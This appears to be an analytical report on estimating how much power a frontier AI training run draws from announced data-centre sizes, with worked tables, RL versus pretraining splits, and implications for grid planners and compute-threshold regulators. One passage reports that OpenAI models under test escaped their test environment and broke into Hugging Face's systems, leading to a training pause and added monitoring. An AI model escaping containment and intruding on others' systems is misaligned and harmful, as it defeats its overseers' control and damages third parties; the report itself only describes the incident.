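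Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.3 GW in April 2026. At 100,000 GPUs, Astra needed about 209 MW of IT power, or 70% of that capacity. If the 0.3 GW includes cooling and losses, the comparable share is closer to 84%. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, so the share could also have been higher, but it could have been lower if the campus had grown by the time of the run.

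The same run took only about 6% to 11% of OpenAI's fleet power, if it took place in early 2026. Using Abilene's 0.3 GW as the run's power would have overestimated it by less than half. Epoch AI expects the whole Stargate programme to exceed 9 GW by 2029, and using that figure would have overestimated the run's power by a factor of more than 40.

### What kept running when developers held back a large run

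If a developer's largest run used most of its power, stopping the run would leave most of the developer's chips idle. Two delays in 2026 provide a partial test of this.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations went ahead. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

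According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It held them back for at least a few days after the restart.

This is good evidence that OpenAI had plenty of other work for its chips, but weak evidence of how much power the large run needed. OpenAI gave no chip counts or megawatts. Right after the incident, it had also paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and on 18 August "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It is also unclear whether the large run had started before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run.

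Even a complete stop might have been hard to see from outside. If the run was as large as Astra's, at 209 MW, and its chips sat idle throughout, its power draw would have fallen by about 90 MW. This assumes the 90% load used earlier for training and the 46% that BLOOM's servers drew when idle. OpenAI's fleet had very roughly 3 to 4 GW in August, based on the spending estimates, so its total would have fallen by 2% to 3%. If OpenAI gave the chips to other teams, the drop would have been smaller.

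The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference. In RL, the model generates attempts by inference, which took 71% of the GPU-hours in Ai2's final RL run for the larger Olmo 3 model. If OpenAI's run divides its time similarly and OpenAI monitors all of the attempts, monitoring adds about 14% to the run's compute. Anyone estimating the run's share of power would have to decide whether to count monitoring as part of the run or the rest of the fleet.

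#### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a delay to pretraining of a new frontier base model, despite the word "halts" in its headline. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. He described the delay as at least six weeks and said that no security incident had prompted it.

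Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the two announcements describe the same delay. That seems right, because six weeks is more than a month and the October filing came just before the planned start. The post also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company is the only source for both dates.

In Anthropic's case the run had apparently not started, so it was not drawing any power that could fall. The company was short of capacity for customers and had plenty of research to do, so it probably used the chips for other work. It released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It also had little financial reason to leave chips idle, because it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total, and The Indian Express reports that it owes most of this however much capacity it uses.

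The delay does affect the run's share over the year. A four-month run that started on 1 November would have used half of its energy in 2026. Starting in January moves all of it to 2027, so another run becomes the largest in Anthropic's 2026 figures, although the company's plans for the model may not have changed.

Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. Until now it has described its compute as one shared pool. If ordinary work can't use the restricted chips, some of them may sit idle between large runs. The restricted cluster's size would also limit the largest run, but Anthropic hasn't published that size.

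### From a headline to a training run

News reports usually describe a campus by a single number, such as "a 1 GW AI data centre". Estimating the power of a training run from that number requires answering five questions. The table below works through them for a hypothetical 1 GW campus. The percentages are assumptions chosen to cover plausible cases, and each row applies to the power remaining after the row above.

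| Question | Low assumption | Power left | High assumption | Power left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced size | | 1,000 MW | | 1,000 MW |
| How much has both power and working chips? | 40% | 400 MW | 100% | 1,000 MW |
| Is the figure facility or IT power? | Facility, PUE of 1.4 | 286 MW | IT | 1,000 MW |
| How much does the developer itself use? | 50% | 143 MW | 100% | 1,000 MW |
| How much of that goes to R&D? | 35% | 50 MW | 90% | 900 MW |
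| How much of the R&D power does the largest job use? | 20% | 10 MW | 80% | 720 MW |

The largest job on this campus could use between 10 and 720 MW. The geometric mean, which the GPT-4.5 estimate also used, is about 85 MW. The extremes are unlikely because all five assumptions would have to be at the low end or all five at the high end, but even 720 MW is well below the reported campus size.

#### How much has power and working chips

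Companies often announce the final size of a campus years before they finish it. SpaceX's capacity in September 2026 was just over half of what it expected to have by the end of the year, so a report could reasonably use either number. Company filings and satellite images of cooling equipment can help date each phase.

Chips can also arrive long before they are ready to use. The cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months. A building can therefore have an electricity connection and all its chips while doing very little computing.

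#### Facility or IT power

At a PUE of 1.4, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has 714 MW of IT power for its computing equipment. The table applies the same correction to the 400 MW that is running. If it's unclear whether a reported figure is facility power or IT power, the chip count can help. For example, 450,000 GB200s need about 940 MW of IT power, so if a site is reported to have 1 GW and that many chips, the 1 GW is probably IT power.

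According to Epoch AI, GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so a source that counts only the GPUs could list the same 1 GW campus as 400 MW.

#### Who the tenants are

A site's owner is not always its main user. SpaceX still owned the first Colossus site after Anthropic had rented all of it, and Amazon owns Rainier, though Anthropic is probably the main user there.

For a company such as Google, even a list of tenants would not fully show how a campus's power is used. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. That half included both outside customers' work and inference for Google DeepMind's Gemini models.

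#### Research and inference

The low value of 35% is for a site like Rainier, where most chips served users, and the high value of 90% is for one like Abilene, where one training run took most of the operating capacity. If nothing is known about the site, the developer's company-wide split is a reasonable starting point, but it can be badly wrong for a single campus such as Rainier. The split can also change over the day, so an evening estimate for Rainier would be too high for the afternoon.

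#### One job among many

The last row is the most uncertain. Meta's largest disclosed run needed only about a third as many chips as Meta had in the cluster it built for frontier models. Epoch AI guesses that Meta didn't share the cluster with its recommendation teams, so Meta probably used the rest for other AI research, unless it had not yet put those chips to use. By contrast, Astra took 70% or more of Abilene. The high values in the last two rows, 90% and 80%, multiply to 72%, so the high case roughly describes a campus run as Abilene may have been.

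Most of the uncertainty would remain even with better information about the building. If an observer knew that all 1,000 MW was IT power, that every chip was working and that one developer used the whole campus, the largest job could still draw anywhere from 70 to 720 MW. A chip count for the run is much more useful. A run on 100,000 GB200s draws about 209 MW, whatever the size of the campus.

The share of a developer's power that goes to its largest training run is the run's power divided by that of the developer's whole fleet. For a developer with 3 GW of IT power, the 10, 85 and 720 MW cases are 0.3%, 3% and 24%. Dividing by the power of the 1 GW campus instead would give 1%, 8.5% and 72%.

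### When a run is bigger than the campus

The procedure assumes that the largest job stays on one site. If the job spans several sites, the observer can make the opposite mistake and treat the power of one campus as a limit on the whole run, when it limits only the part that takes place there.

An RL run is the most likely kind to be spread across campuses, because the generators can work far from the trainer. If a developer had 100 MW of trainers at one campus and all its generators elsewhere, the generators would need about 250 MW at the proportions in Ai2's run. Even a perfect measurement of the job at the first campus would then cover only 100 MW of a roughly 350 MW run.

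Pretraining is harder to spread across sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, an average of about 0.8 GW per site, but it expects developers to build campuses of several gigawatts first. The size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3x a year. The power of the largest runs has grown at nearly the same rate, 2.2x a year, so developers seem to have needed little long-distance training to scale their runs.

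For now, it is probably reasonable to assume that a pretraining run stays within one campus or a few nearby ones. That assumption is weaker for RL, and it will get weaker if RL keeps taking a larger part of training. Project names can also be ambiguous. "Rainier" refers to sites in three states, so you couldn't tell from a report that a model trained "on Rainier" which campus's power to use, or whether the run used more than one.

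### What grid planners and regulators can infer

A grid planner mostly needs to know a campus's peak facility power, and the first two questions are enough to establish it. The division between training and inference matters less, because the developer can fill the campus with either. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are a reason not to assume that demand will fall when a company pauses a large run, since chips moved to other work still draw power, and so do idle ones.

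The size of the largest job does matter for sudden changes in power demand. The chips in a pretraining run work in lockstep, so if the job crashes they all stop together. If servers draw 90% of full load in training and 46% when idle, a crash would cut demand within moments by about 320 MW for the 720 MW job in the example and by about 4 MW for the 10 MW job. The announced campus size is 1 GW in both cases, so a planner who needs to know the size of the drop would have to ask the developer.

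A planner with a detailed record of the campus's load could guess, though not very reliably, what the campus is running. Pretraining tends to draw steady power apart from rapid swings, while demand from users rises and falls over the day. But a developer that trains in the evening when user demand is low, as Anthropic reportedly did at Rainier, would flatten that daily pattern, and batteries and power-smoothing software would hide the rapid swings. Steady load could therefore come from one huge run or from a mix of jobs whose power use balances out.

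A regulator may want to know whether a developer has trained a model with more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. At an MFU of 0.23, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, a GB200 does about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations an hour, so a run of that size needs about 48 million chip-hours. Finishing it in four months takes about 16,500 chips and 35 MW of IT power. The power needed falls to 23 MW at the top of their MFU range (0.35) and rises to 53 MW at the bottom (0.15).

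A run over this threshold would therefore use only a few percent of a 1 GW campus's power. Nearly every large AI site has enough power for one, including sites that only run inference, so the size of a campus can't show that a developer has crossed the threshold, though it can sometimes rule this out. With the same chips, a site with 10 MW of IT power would need about nine months even at the most favourable utilisation, so a quick run over the threshold could not have happened there alone.

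Site power also limits how much computation a site can do. If all 1 GW of the campus's power went to IT equipment and the campus trained one model for four months, it could perform about 29 times the threshold number of calculations at the middle utilisation. This limit doesn't help a regulator much if the developer can add chips at other sites, because a threshold based on calculations applies to the model, wherever the developer trained it. To check a model against the threshold, the regulator needs the developer's records of how many chips the run used, for how long and at what utilisation.
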